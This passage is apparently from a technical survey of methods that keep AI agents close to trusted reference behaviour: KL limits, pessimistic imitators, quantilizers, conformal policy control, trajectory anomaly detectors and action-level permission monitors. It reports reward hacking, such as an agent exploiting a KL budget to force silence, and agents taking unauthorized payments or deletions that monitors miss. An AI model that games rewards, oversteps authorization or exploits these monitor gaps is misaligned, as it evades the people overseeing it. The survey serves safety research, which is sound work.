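A developer can also avoid comparing transcripts by training a language model on the behavior of people they trust and limiting how far an agent may depart from that model. Reinforcement learning on language models often works this way, with a penalty on the KL divergence from a "base policy" that only predicts text. The limit protects against harm only if the base policy imitates those people well.

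Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) show in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that closeness to a model of a trusted policy doesn't imply closeness to the policy itself. In their simplest example, which uses a coin, the trusted policy never chooses heads, but the model gives heads a probability of 5%. The divergence of the trusted policy from the model is only −ln 0.95, or about 0.05 nats, so the model looks accurate. An agent that copies the model exactly has zero divergence from the model but infinite divergence from the trusted policy, because it sometimes chooses heads and the trusted policy never does.

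KL divergence depends on the order of the two policies. Training on human data reduces KL(trusted‖model), which is large when the model gives low probability to something people do but rises little when the model gives some probability to things people never do. A reward-seeking agent can exploit this second kind of error. In the earlier three-aisle example, an error of 0.001 in the behavior model was enough for a KL-regularized policy to choose the unseen aisle.

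### Why more human data doesn't close the gap

The coin example shows only that the gap can exist, but Cohen and colleagues' main theorem shows that an ideal learner would have it too. The theorem's base policy, ξ, is a form of Solomonoff induction, an idealized kind of Bayesian prediction that considers every computable model of the data. A model whose program is n bits long starts with weight 2⁻ⁿ, so shorter programs count for more. ξ combines the models' predictions using these weights after they have been updated on a history in which trusted people chose the actions.

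Let E be an event that has never happened before and happens now, and let U be the agent's utility function, such as the sum of its rewards. For any target value v below the best achievable, the theorem says that some policy π exceeds v and has a small divergence from ξ over the agent's remaining lifetime. The proof gives this bound, a little tighter than the one in the theorem's statement:

KL(π‖ξ) ≤ Δ bits, where Δ = K(U) + K(E) + K(v · ξ(h)) + d

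K is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes something, and h is the history so far. The third term is a number the program needs to detect when its search has found a good enough policy. The constant d covers the code for the search itself. One bit is 0.69 nats.

The proof constructs the policy in a few steps:

1. Take any program that predicts what the trusted people do, and write a variant of it. The variant makes the same predictions until E happens, and from then on it predicts a policy that pursues U.
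2. The variant is at most Δ bits longer than the original, so its starting weight is at least 2^(−Δ) times as large.
3. Until E happens, the two programs make identical predictions. No amount of data from before E can change the ratio of their weights.
4. Every program has such a variant, so when E happens, at least a share 2^(−Δ) of the mixture predicts that the people will start pursuing U.
5. An agent that does start pursuing U pays at most Δ bits for the switch. It pays nothing more afterward, however long it continues.

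If Δ were 30 bits, the mixture would give the switch a probability of about one in a billion, and a budget of 21 nats would be enough to allow it. The 30 bits is only an illustration, since program lengths depend on the programming language. Even if the trusted people would never behave this way, the mixture can't rule the behavior out, because it has no data on what they would do after E.

The bound has no term for the amount of human data, so more data can help only by using up the simple events that haven't happened yet. This is extremely slow. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that goes to infinity. Even reaching a particular time step counts as such an event, and some very late time steps have short descriptions. An agent can therefore imitate people until a simple new event happens and then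 use its whole budget.

Cohen and colleagues also consider replacing KL divergence with total variation distance, and find it worse. Under a total variation limit, the only actions that become more likely than under the base policy are the ones that maximize the agent's utility, even if the base policy is a perfect copy of the trusted one. Unlike a total variation limit, any finite KL limit ensures that actions that are impossible under the base policy stay impossible. This rules out nothing for a language model, because it gives every possible action a nonzero probability.

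The theorem proves that such a policy exists within the budget, but not that training would find it. It is also about an algorithm that nobody can run. Whether the outcome is bad depends on the utility function. Cohen and colleagues assume that a nearly maximal score under an imperfect reward is dangerous, for instance because the agent gets it by taking control of the reward.

### The silent teacher

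To see whether real models behave similarly, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model, was the base policy and also played the student. Another model rated each of the student's replies from 0 to 1 for how positive it sounded, and the rating was the agent's reward. An episode lasted 256 tokens.

A fixed penalty per token didn't work well. The agent ignored a small penalty once it had found a rewarding strategy, and it never started learning under a large one. The researchers therefore built a limit into the agent's network that gave each episode a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats. They trained three agents with 20 nats and four with 10, and discarded one of the 10-nat agents because it had learned too little.

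With 20 nats, the agents learned to send empty messages. The student then sent empty replies too, which count as neutral and earn a reward of 0.5. The agents also switched from double to single spacing to fit more replies into the episode. Almost all of the divergence from Mixtral came at the start, because once the transcript contained several empty messages, Mixtral itself predicted more of them. With 10 nats, the agents couldn't force complete silence, but they used almost the whole budget moving toward it.

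GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of transcripts and usually preferred the teacher with the smaller budget, or with no training at all:

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 10 nats against the base model | 15.3% to 84.7% | 29.0% to 71.0% |
| 20 nats against the base model | 11.3% to 88.7% | 4.0% to 96.0% |
| 20 nats against 10 nats | 17.7% to 82.3% | 14.3% to 85.7% |

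An agent that always behaves in a certain way can stay within a budget of 10 nats only if the base model gives that behavior a probability of at least e⁻¹⁰, or about one in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering a student with silence. If they are right, the agents were further from real teachers than from the base model that imitates them. Their guess is plausible, but nobody has counted such conversations.

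The researchers then doubled the episode to 512 tokens and kept the total budget the same, which halved the average divergence per token (from 0.078 to 0.039 nats for the larger budget). Empty messages were still about as frequent as before with the 10-nat budget, and they were more frequent with the 20-nat budget. A longer episode leaves more time after the switch, when the new behavior adds almost no divergence. A support test that averages over tokens would rate the longer episodes as closer to the base model.

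The experiment supports part of the theory, that an agent can push an imitative model into a simple behavior that people wouldn't show, with only a small penalty. It didn't involve an unprecedented event, and the harm was mild. In the theory, the behavior is simple because it earns a high reward, but silence is simple for other reasons.

### An imitator that asks for help

The remedy that Cohen and colleagues propose is to change the base policy. They take it from the 2021 paper on imitation in environments that never restart. The imitator keeps a set of plausible models of the demonstrator. A model belongs to the set if its posterior weight is at least α times the total weight of all models that are at least as likely, itself included. For each action, the imitator uses the lowest probability that any model in this set gives it:

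ν_α(a|h) = min over plausible models ν of ν(a|h)

When the models disagree, these minimums add up to less than 1. With the remaining probability, the imitator asks the demonstrator to choose.

Suppose an office agent has three plausible models of its demonstrator:

| Action | Model A | Model B | Model C | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply to the sender | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
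| Ask a colleague | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Forward outside the company | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0.03 | 0 |

An ordinary Bayesian imitator with equal weights averages its models' probabilities, so an agent regularized to it can always forward the email with a KL divergence of only 3.4 nats. The pessimistic imitator asks for help 20% of the time and gives forwarding zero probability, so no finite KL budget allows an agent regularized to it to forward the email.

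The guarantee follows directly from the minimum. If the true demonstrator μ is one of the plausible models, the imitator never gives an action more probability than μ does. Smaller probabilities in the base policy make the divergence larger, so

KL(π‖ν_α) ≥ KL(π‖μ)

for every policy π. An agent that stays within a budget of the imitator therefore stays within the same budget of the real person. If the person would never take some action in the current situation, the agent won't either. This recovers the strict support constraint, with the person's own behavior as the boundary.

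Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the true demonstrator stays in the plausible set forever with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is its starting weight. They illustrate the method with a travel agent who picks restaurants for three clients, each of whom leaves if the recommendations clearly stop matching their taste. The imitator had about half a million models of her, with α set to 10⁻¹⁴. In 20 simulations of 32,768 steps each, it asked for help an average of 487 times per simulation, and no client left. A client needed a recommendation on about three steps in eight, so the imitator asked for help with roughly 4% of recommendations.

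The theory guarantees much less than this. Requests for help become rarer, in the sense that the cubes of their probabilities have a finite expected sum over all time. But the bound on that sum contains 1/α³. For the travel agent, if all models start with equal weight, the bound is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, while the sum over 32,768 steps can't exceed 32,768. A smaller α makes it more certain that the true demonstrator is in the set, but weakens the bound further.

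The guarantee also requires the class of models to contain the true demonstrator. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda admit that this is often unrealistic, since a computer model will never match a person exactly. An agent may also have no permitted action, so it needs permission to do nothing and preferably a person on call.

### Attempts to make it practical

Nobody knows how to compute the pessimistic imitator for models of realistic size, so Cohen and colleagues ran no experiments on it. They suggest an ensemble of networks might be a step toward it, but are reluctant to recommend one where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the ensemble covers all the relevant possibilities. Networks trained on the same data may well miss the same possibilities.

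A related method does run on existing models, although its paper doesn't present it as an approximation of the imitator. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) starts with k models. The algorithm picks one at random, draws an output y from it, and accepts y with probability

(average of the s lowest probabilities of y) / (average of all k probabilities of y)

The algorithm abstains if it rejects R outputs in a row. With s = 1 and R = 1, its probability of producing y is exactly the lowest probability that any of the models gives y. With the office agent's three models, it replies to the sender 60% of the time, asks a colleague 20% of the time and abstains otherwise, as the pessimistic imitator would. Allowing a second attempt (R = 2) reduces abstention from 20% to 4% but raises the probability of replying to 72%. Model B's probability of replying is only 60%, so the algorithm's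 probabilities no longer stay at or below those of every model.

Real language models weaken the rule further. Each gives every text a positive probability, so the minimum across models is also positive, and forwarding the email would be unlikely instead of impossible. The method also depends on enough of the models being safe. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) shows that the method's security drops sharply when an adversary controls the unsafe models. The paper proposes a version called reliable consensus sampling, which tracks acceptance probabilities after failed attempts and excludes models that appear unsafe for the task.

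### Detectors trained on agent runs

Researchers have also built detectors that look for unusual agent runs directly. *Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) first tested standard methods on off-the-shelf embeddings. It embedded each step of a run, averaged the results into one vector, and applied three common anomaly detectors, which had F1 scores of 0.53, 0.55 and 0.69. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged runs that are anomalous, with recall, the share of anomalous runs that are flagged. Flagging every run in this test set would score about 0.63, so two of the three detectors did worse than that.

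Advani blames the averaging. One strange step in a ten-step run makes up only a tenth of the average, so the run still looks normal. Averaging also removes the order of the steps.

Trajectory Guard turns the task description into one vector and uses a recurrent network, which reads the steps in order, to turn the run into another. Training moves each task's vector closer to that of its own run and farther from those of runs that belong to other tasks. The model also learns to reconstruct normal sequences, so a badly formed one should have a large reconstruction error. The training data were 5,752 normal runs from two public collections, one with steps in plain language and the other with structured tool calls.

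The detector scored an F1 of 0.88 on one collection and 0.94 on the other. On validation data, it scored 0.92 when trained on both task matching and reconstruction, 0.82 with task matching alone, and 0.75 with reconstruction alone. But the anomalies in these tests were synthetic. GPT-5 made them by inserting one to three wrong steps into normal runs, and Advani chose the detection threshold using anomalies made the same way, which he acknowledges risks circularity. Many of the inserted steps are also harmless, such as closing a music app partway through a task.

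Advani also tested Trajectory Guard on two sets of failed or anomalous runs. It flagged 86% of 3,802 anomalous runs from a security benchmark and 92% of 184 failure logs from multi-agent systems. Neither set included normal runs, so these figures don't show its false alarm rate there, and a detector that flagged everything would score 100%. Trajectory Guard's F1 also fell from 0.96 for runs of two to five steps to 0.87 for runs of 11 or more, which are still short for an agent.

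In *TrajAD*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used only synthetic anomalies. They took correct runs from 13 tasks, including mathematics, programming and household robotics, changed one step in each run, and had a language model continue from the error. Some changes made the task fail, some added useless steps, and others made the agent carry on when it should have stopped. The resulting dataset, TrajBench, has 63,484 runs, half of them normal. Human reviewers agreed with the type of error in 96.2% of a sample and with its location in 94.5%.

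Liu and colleagues then trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, on the labeled runs. Its F1, averaged over normal and anomalous runs, rose from 70% without training to 82%. It also identified the faulty step, with a roughly matching description, in 54% of cases, while no untrained model exceeded 10%. When the researchers left household robotics out of the training data, the trained model scored 83% on household robotics, almost the same as when they included it.

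TrajAD therefore detects certain kinds of error, even in a new domain, but it isn't a test of support because it was trained on examples of what goes wrong. A support test uses only the log of earlier runs and should flag any departure from them, including those nobody anticipated when labeling the data.

### Tests on natural failures

No published study appears to have scored language agents' runs by their support in a log and then checked whether the unsupported runs did more harm. The closest studies measure how far a run is from earlier successful ones.

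Naagarajan and Streif did this with naturally occurring failures. Their agent handled airline and retail requests in τ-bench, a simulated customer-service environment where success depends on the final state of a database. They recorded the agent's activations just before each action and computed the average and spread over 64 successful runs. A step's score is its distance from that average, and a run's score is the highest score among its steps. This is close to a trajectory support test, although distance from a single average could penalize an uncommon way of succeeding.

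On 660 runs, the activation score had an AUROC of 0.787, compared with 0.551 for text embeddings. Counting steps alone gave 0.716, since failed runs tended to be longer. After a correction for transcript length, the activation score fell to 0.679. For failures with no warning sign, not even a tool error, it was 0.624.

Such scores are hard to use when failures are rare. Naagarajan and Streif set the threshold so that it flagged 10% of good runs. If 1% of runs fail, 1,000 runs would produce about six detected failures and roughly 100 false alarms, so only 6% of the alarms would be real. They recommend using the score to decide which runs a person should review first. In most of the failures they studied, the agent gave up too early, which is unhelpful but rarely dangerous.

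Other detectors of this type have similar gaps. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (Yeh, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses 100 successful runs to model how a language model's internal state normally changes over a run. Its method found faulty steps better than prompted language models did, but only in runs already known to have failed. In *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories* (2025), the anomalies that two detectors missed closely resembled normal behavior, so a support test would presumably miss them too.

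A log also goes out of date when the agent changes. In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, Dubey (2026) fitted monitors to healthy runs using observable signals such as the text of each step, the tools used and the time taken. A monitor fitted to runs of Qwen2.5-7B had an AUROC of 0.527 when applied to Llama 3.1-8B with the same tasks and tools, and it raised false alarms on 75% of healthy runs. Refitting it to Llama's own runs raised the AUROC to 0.885. Naagarajan and Streif likewise found that their reference doesn't carry over to a different agent. A company that replaces its model would therefore need to collect a new log, and would have no usable test for the new agent until it did.

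Dubey injected most of the failures in his study. The monitors, when applied to natural failures without refitting, caught one of three runs with made-up results and ranked failed runs as more normal than healthy ones.

One of his tests used 604 runs from the ATBench benchmark, labeled for safety instead of task success. His main monitor had an AUROC of 0.779 and flagged 31% of the unsafe runs. A simpler distance measure had an AUROC of 0.457, slightly worse than guessing. The main monitor flagged 51% of the runs in which the agent used more privileges than it should have, but only 4% of those in which the agent gave inaccurate information.

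## Can a limit on departure from past behavior guarantee a level of risk?

A limit on the density ratio requires that no run become more than β times as likely under a new policy as under a reference policy, usually the one that produced the log. If the reference policy's rate of harm is known, the new policy's rate can be at most β times as high. An anomaly score can rank an agent's runs, but it doesn't give a rate of harm.

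### From a ratio to a rate of harm

Let p_ref(τ) and p_π(τ) be the probabilities of a run τ under the reference policy and the new policy. Let h(τ) be 1 if the run does harm and 0 otherwise. If p_π(τ) ≤ β · p_ref(τ) for every run, then

P_π(harm) = Σ p_π(τ) · h(τ) ≤ β · Σ p_ref(τ) · h(τ) = β · P_ref(harm)

If the reference policy does harm in 1 of 100,000 runs and β is 100, the new policy does harm in at most 1 of 1,000. This bound holds even if nobody knows in advance which runs are harmful, and the harm can depend on any combination of steps. If the office agent's reference policy never emails someone outside the company after reading the confidential file, the new policy never does either.

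The new policy's rate of harm reaches the limit of 1 in 1,000 only if the policy makes every harmful run 100 times as common. A change unrelated to harm would leave the rate at 1 in 100,000. But without information about which runs are harmful, no smaller limit is guaranteed. The reference rate also has to be estimated, and it takes about 300,000 runs, all of them harmless, to be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 100,000.

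The limit has to apply to the whole run, because ratios multiply from step to step. If each of 100 actions can become 1.1 times as likely, the whole run can become 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 13,800, times as likely, and the bound on harm rises to 14%. To keep the whole-run ratio at or below 100, the limit per action would have to be 1.047 for a 100-step run and 1.0046 for a 1,000-step run.

A support constraint sets no useful limit on how much more likely a harmful run can become. Strict support rules out only runs that have zero probability under the reference policy, so a harmful run that the reference policy produces once in 100,000 runs can become the only thing the new policy does. Requiring each action to have a probability of at least ε under the reference policy does set a limit, because the new policy can then make an action at most 1/ε times as likely. But with ε = 0.01, that limit is a factor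 of 100 per action and 10²⁰⁰ over 100 actions.

Limits on average divergence fall in between. The next table assumes a reference policy that causes harm in 1 of 100,000 runs. Any policy that meets the first limit in the table also meets the others. χ² divergence is the average density ratio under the new policy, minus 1.

| Limit on the distribution of runs | Highest possible rate of harm |
|---|---|
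| Density ratio of at most 100 for every run | 0.1% |
| χ² divergence of at most 99 | 3.1% |
| KL divergence of at most 4.6 nats | 46% |
| Strict support only | 100% |

KL divergence limits risk so poorly because it averages the logarithm of the probability ratio. A policy can make harmful runs 46,000 times as common, yet the log ratio for each of them is only 10.7 nats.

The ratio limit applies equally to rare successes. If the reference policy solves a problem in 1 of 10,000 runs, a policy with β = 100 can solve it in at most 1 of 100 runs.

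### Quantilizers

The alignment literature has its own version of this bound. Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer while at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organization. MIRI's 2015 announcement, *New paper*, gives the example of a system told to make money on the stock market, with a utility function that doesn't account for whether the system causes a crash. A system that maximizes a function with such an omission may sacrifice something its operators care about.

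A quantilizer ranks the actions in a reference distribution by score, then picks at random from the top fraction q. Carey (2019) shows in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* that a quantilizer chooses any action at most 1/q times as often as the reference does, so β = 1/q. Suppose 1 in 100,000 of the reference's plans would crash the market, and those plans have the highest scores. A maximizer always picks one of them, while a quantilizer with q = 0.01 picks one 0.1% of the time. At q = 1 the quantilizer only imitates the reference, and as q approaches 0 it takes the highest-scoring action in the support, like an offline agent with only a support constraint.

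In Carey's presentation of Taylor's guarantee, the true value of an action is the sum of the stated reward U and a hidden part I that the designer left out. If I is never positive and averages at least −k over the demonstrations, a quantilizer's expected true value is at least its expected stated reward minus k/q. No other strategy has a better guarantee under these assumptions.

The assumption that I is never positive matters because hidden benefits in the demonstrations can mask hidden harm. Suppose nine out of ten demonstrated actions have a hidden benefit of 1, and the tenth, which has the highest stated reward, has a hidden harm of 9. The hidden effects of the demonstrations average to zero, but a quantilizer with q = 0.1 picks the tenth action every time. Carey proves that if I has no upper or lower limit, only plain imitation has any guarantee. The bound on the rate of harm avoids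 this problem because it counts harm without subtracting benefits.

Carey tested quantilizers on three tasks with misleading rewards. In Mountain Car, the stated reward favored being far to the right, and a standard learning agent stayed on the right-hand hill without going to the finish. In Hopper, the stated reward favored leaning forward, and the agent fell over. In Video Pinball, the agent trapped the ball between two bumpers to score indefinitely. The quantilizers learned by behavioral cloning from the highest-scoring human runs, chosen from 901 in Mountain Car, 3,835 in Hopper and 380 in Video Pinball.

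The quantilizers outperformed the reward-maximizing agent on all three tasks, but only the one with q = 0.01 on Hopper was substantially better than imitation of all the runs. On the other two tasks, quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. The theory offered a guarantee only for Video Pinball. Cloning the selected runs also gives only an approximate quantilizer, since the trained network can produce behavior that none of those runs contained.

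How often an agent quantilizes matters as much as q. Carey treats the choice of a complete policy as a single action, so the factor of 1/q applies once per run. An agent that quantilized at each of 100 steps with q = 0.5 could reach a ratio of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. The agent in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) also chooses once. It explores every state, picks one at random from those whose observed reward is above a threshold, and stays there. If 100 states pass the threshold and one of them has a falsely high reward, the agent picks that state 1% of the time, whereas a maximizer might always choose it.

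*Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggests building a quantilizer by sampling from a suitably conditioned generative model. A simpler approximation is to draw n outputs from a reference model and keep the one with the highest score, which makes no output more than n times as likely as it was under the reference model. This works for a language model's drafts, but an agent acting in the world would need to simulate n complete runs before carrying one out.

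### Limiting visits instead of runs

For harm that adds up over steps, a visitation ratio can replace the whole-run ratio. If the new policy visits no state-action pair more than C times as often as the reference policy does, its expected total harm is at most C times the reference policy's, and C need not grow with the length of the run. But a visitation ratio does not account for harm that comes from a new combination of steps, as the office agent's runs showed.

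Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, used visitation distributions to prevent reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high score on the reward it was given but does badly by the intended one. They call the given reward a proxy and assume that its correlation with the true reward is r on the reference policy's visits. Outside those visits the two can differ by any amount. With each gain over the reference policy measured in standard deviations of that reward, they prove that

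true gain ≥ (1/r) · [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²)]

where χ² is the divergence between the two policies' visitation distributions. The theorem requires the new policy to visit only pairs that the reference policy visits. Support is therefore a precondition, and the divergence determines how much the guarantee is worth. With r = 0.8 and a proxy gain of 0.4, a divergence of 0.25 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.125. With a divergence of 1, the policy could be worse than the reference by 0.25.

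ORPO (occupancy-regularized policy optimization) subtracts a multiple of √χ² from the proxy reward. It estimates the χ² divergence with a discriminator, a network trained to tell the two policies' visits apart. Unlike offline methods, ORPO lets the agent act while it learns.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested ORPO in simulators where optimizing the proxy leads to bad results. The traffic proxy is average speed, so self-driving cars learn to block the on-ramps to keep highway traffic moving freely. The pandemic proxy omits the political cost of lockdowns, and the glucose proxy emphasizes the price of insulin over the patient's health. In a small grid, a robot that should water tomatoes can instead stand in a sprinkler that makes every plant look watered. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, and higher is better.

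| Task | Reference policy | Proxy, no limit | KL limit on actions | χ² limit on state-action visits | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomato grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

The glucose task shows why limiting actions can fail. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step stays close to the reference policy's actions, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, in general, almost no limit on action distributions can guarantee an improvement in true reward.

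In a fifth test, a language model wrote single responses, so limiting actions and limiting visits were equivalent. With a larger reward model standing in for the true reward, the χ² penalty scored 16.94, the usual KL penalty 16.81 and the reference model 16.37. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the two kinds of limit to differ for language-model agents that use tools or hold long conversations.

These results use the best penalty strength in each case, chosen using the true reward. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, note that this choice is impossible when the true reward is unknown. They also found that ORPO's policies still visited pairs that the reference policy never visits, which violates the theorem's precondition. The discriminator had too few training updates to estimate the ratios accurately, and training it longer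 substantially reduced these visits.

Liu and colleagues also train a policy against the worst reward function that has the assumed correlation with the proxy. Their guarantee is slightly tighter, at 0.14 instead of 0.125 in the example with a divergence of 0.25. Their policies had better worst-case returns than ORPO's, but those figures exclude any run that visited a state-action pair the reference policy never visits. On such a pair, the worst-case reward has no lower limit.

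### Conformal policy control

In all of these methods, someone has to choose β, q or a penalty strength. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang et al., 2026) starts from the acceptable rate of violations, α, and uses data to find the corresponding limit. The method, CPC, needs a safe policy π₀ whose violation rate is already at most α, and an optimized policy π₁ that may be unsafe.

The safe policy first acts in a range of situations, and someone records whether each action broke a rule. Part of this data can help train the optimized policy, and the rest is for calibration. CPC then defines a family of policies between the two by clipping the density ratio:

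π^(β)(a|x) = min(π₁(a|x), β · π₀(a|x)) / ψ(β)

where x is the situation and ψ(β) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Because of that division, β isn't the final limit on the ratio, which can be as high as β/ψ(β). Suppose a safe policy sends the warehouse robot down three aisles 90%, 9.9% and 0.1% of the time, while the optimized policy takes the third aisle 98% of the time and each of the others 1%.

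| β | First aisle | Second aisle | Third aisle | Largest ratio to the safe policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 90% | 9.9% | 0.1% | 1 |
| 1 | 47.6% | 47.6% | 4.8% | 48 |
| 10 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 333 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 1% | 98% | 980 |

To choose β, CPC estimates each candidate policy's violation rate from the calibration data. It weights recorded action i by wᵢ, its probability under the candidate divided by its probability under the policy that produced the data:

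estimated risk = (Σ wᵢ · ℓᵢ + w_max · B) / (Σ wᵢ + w_max)

Here ℓᵢ is the recorded loss, which in the simplest case is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, and B is the largest possible loss. The terms with w_max represent the next action, which CPC assumes will have the largest weight and the worst outcome. The search starts at the smallest β, which gives the safe policy, and stops before the first value whose estimated risk exceeds α. Choosing the largest β whose estimated risk does not exceed α would instead favor policies whose risk the data understate.

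The last step is rejection sampling. The agent samples an action from the optimized policy and accepts it with probability min(1, β · π₀/π₁), repeating until it accepts one. With β = 10, the robot would accept about 3% of its samples. Lowering the risk therefore takes more computation, but neither policy needs retraining.

Prinster and colleagues prove that the expected loss is at most

α + max(α, B − α) · ε

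where ε is the average relative change in the chosen β when one calibration example is replaced by another. This extra term can dominate when α is small. With α = 0.001 and B = 1, a typical change of just 1% in β raises the bound from 0.1% to about 1.1%. The theorem also assumes exact weights, which are too expensive to compute, so the experiments use approximations.

### The experiments

The first experiment tests a related method that adjusts a threshold on outputs and leaves the policy unchanged. GPT-3.5-Turbo answered medical questions, GPT-4o split the answers into separate claims, and the method removed claims with low confidence scores. The goal was to keep the share of false claims among those that remained at or below a target. GPT-3.5-Turbo also judged which claims were true by comparing them with reference answers. At each of 20 targets between 0.5% and 10%, the average share of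 false claims over 25 random splits of the data was at or below the target. The method kept at least as many true claims as the alternatives, and often many more.

The second experiment used CPC to choose training examples for a prediction model. The three datasets covered robot-arm movement (8,192 records), aircraft noise (1,503) and medical spending (33,005). Each trial started with 48 records and added ten. Selection favored records for which the model's predictions were uncertain, and Prinster and colleagues added an artificial rule that made unusual records more likely to be off limits. CPC held the violation rate to its target of 20% while prediction error fell. In some cases the error was lower than without CPC.

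In the third experiment, a language model with 14 million parameters proposed sequences of 32 symbols in a simulated protein design task. Some pairs of neighboring symbols were forbidden. Without CPC, more than 80% of the model's proposals broke this rule as training continued over 20 rounds. CPC kept the violation rate near the chosen target. With targets above 60%, the best sequences were slightly better than without CPC, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts.

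These experiments support the claim that a user can set a violation rate directly. But the policy-control tests used targets of 20% or more, and a violation meant a noisier label or a wasted proposal. They provide little evidence about targets such as 1 in 1,000, which require much more data. If the largest weight is 100 and the calibration data contain no violations, the weights add up to roughly the number of examples, so about 100,000 examples are needed to bring the estimated risk down to 0.1%. One violation with a weight of 100 would double the number of examples needed.

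### What long agent runs would require

For an agent, the guarantee assumes a safe reference policy, meaning one whose complete runs do harm at a rate of at most α. An earlier version of the same agent could be the reference if enough of its runs have been labeled. CPC also needs the exact probability of each action under both policies. These probabilities are available when both policies are versions of a language model, but not when the reference is human behavior, and a model trained to imitate people may predict their actions inaccurately.

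Even with exact probabilities, whole-run ratios grow so quickly with length that calibration on whole runs would probably choose a policy almost identical to the old one. Clipping each action separately makes sampling easier but weakens the guarantee from Prinster and colleagues' theorem. A 1% change in β could change the probability of a 100-step run by a factor of up to 1.01¹⁰⁰, or about 2.7. In the theorem's general form, this can add as much as 1.7 to the bound on the loss. Since the loss can't exceed 1, the bound then guarantees nothing. Rejection sampling over whole runs is also difficult in practice because an agent can't reject a run after sending its emails. It would have to rehearse the run in a sandbox, and the real environment would have to respond as the sandbox did.

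The environment also has to stay the same between calibration and use. New kinds of request, a changed tool or a person deliberately looking for weaknesses can raise the rate of harm while the agent's own probabilities remain within the limit. The guarantee covers the average over situations and calibration samples, so an overall rate of 1 in 1,000 could come from a rate of 1 in 10 on 1% of requests and no harm on the rest.

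Labeling may take the most work. For the target of 1 in 1,000, someone would have to judge about 100,000 complete runs and look for harms that no single step reveals. A harm that the labelers overlook doesn't count toward α. A cap on the whole-run ratio still limits that harm's rate to β times its rate under the reference policy, but nobody would know the reference rate.

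## How does a trajectory support test compare with a monitor of single actions?

*Agent Safety from Within* (Jiao and Anderson, 2026) describes an agent whose user asks it to reconcile an invoice. The agent pays the right vendor the right amount, but the user had authorized only a review. A monitor that looks for harm should flag the payment, but a support test might not, because the log may contain thousands of runs in which the agent checked an invoice and then paid it.

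The monitor checks whether an action is harmful, while the support test checks whether we have evidence about the trajectory. Neither result determines the other. For example, a payment may be unauthorized even though it resembles earlier ones, and the user may have wanted a payment that the support test flags as unfamiliar.

### What an action-level monitor checks

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can run commands and change files on a user's computer. In auto mode, a monitor handles most of the approvals the user would otherwise give by hand. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three tiers of checks. In the first, fixed rules allow actions that can't change anything, such as reading files, and any narrow exceptions the user has set. The second tier allows edits inside the project folder, since the user can review them through version control. In the third, a language model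 classifier checks all other actions.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't use them to bias the classifier toward approval. It also removes the tools' outputs, which may contain instructions planted by an attacker. As a result, the classifier can't distinguish a job number the agent looked up from one it made up.

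The classifier first gives a quick yes-or-no answer, with instructions to block when in doubt. It then reasons at length about the actions it flagged. The second stage removes most false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through:

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real tool calls) | Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
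| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

An overeager action, such as deleting shared branches after a vague request to clean up, goes beyond what the user would approve. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had consented to.

Consent is hard to judge because users rarely state its limits. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested the permission checkers in Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code on 128 tasks such as canceling jobs and deleting old files. Claude Code's checker approved 13 of 24 out-of-scope actions, Codex's approved 78 of 84, and Qwen Code's approved 28 of 35. The rates at which the checkers blocked authorized and out-of-scope actions didn't differ significantly.

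In 132 of the 143 out-of-scope cases, the agent broke a rule that appeared in neither the request nor the tool outputs, such as a rule to delete only the user's own files. Stronger checker models and extra context didn't reliably help. Adding the missing rules to the requests cut the miss rates from 67–92% to 8–26%. When the agents repeated the tasks with those rules, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs.

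A log could sometimes supply a rule that nobody wrote down. If the agent deleted only the user's own files in its earlier, approved runs, then deleting a colleague's file is unsupported. This works only if the recorded state includes who owns each file and the agent that produced the log wasn't already overstepping.

### Guards that judge a whole run

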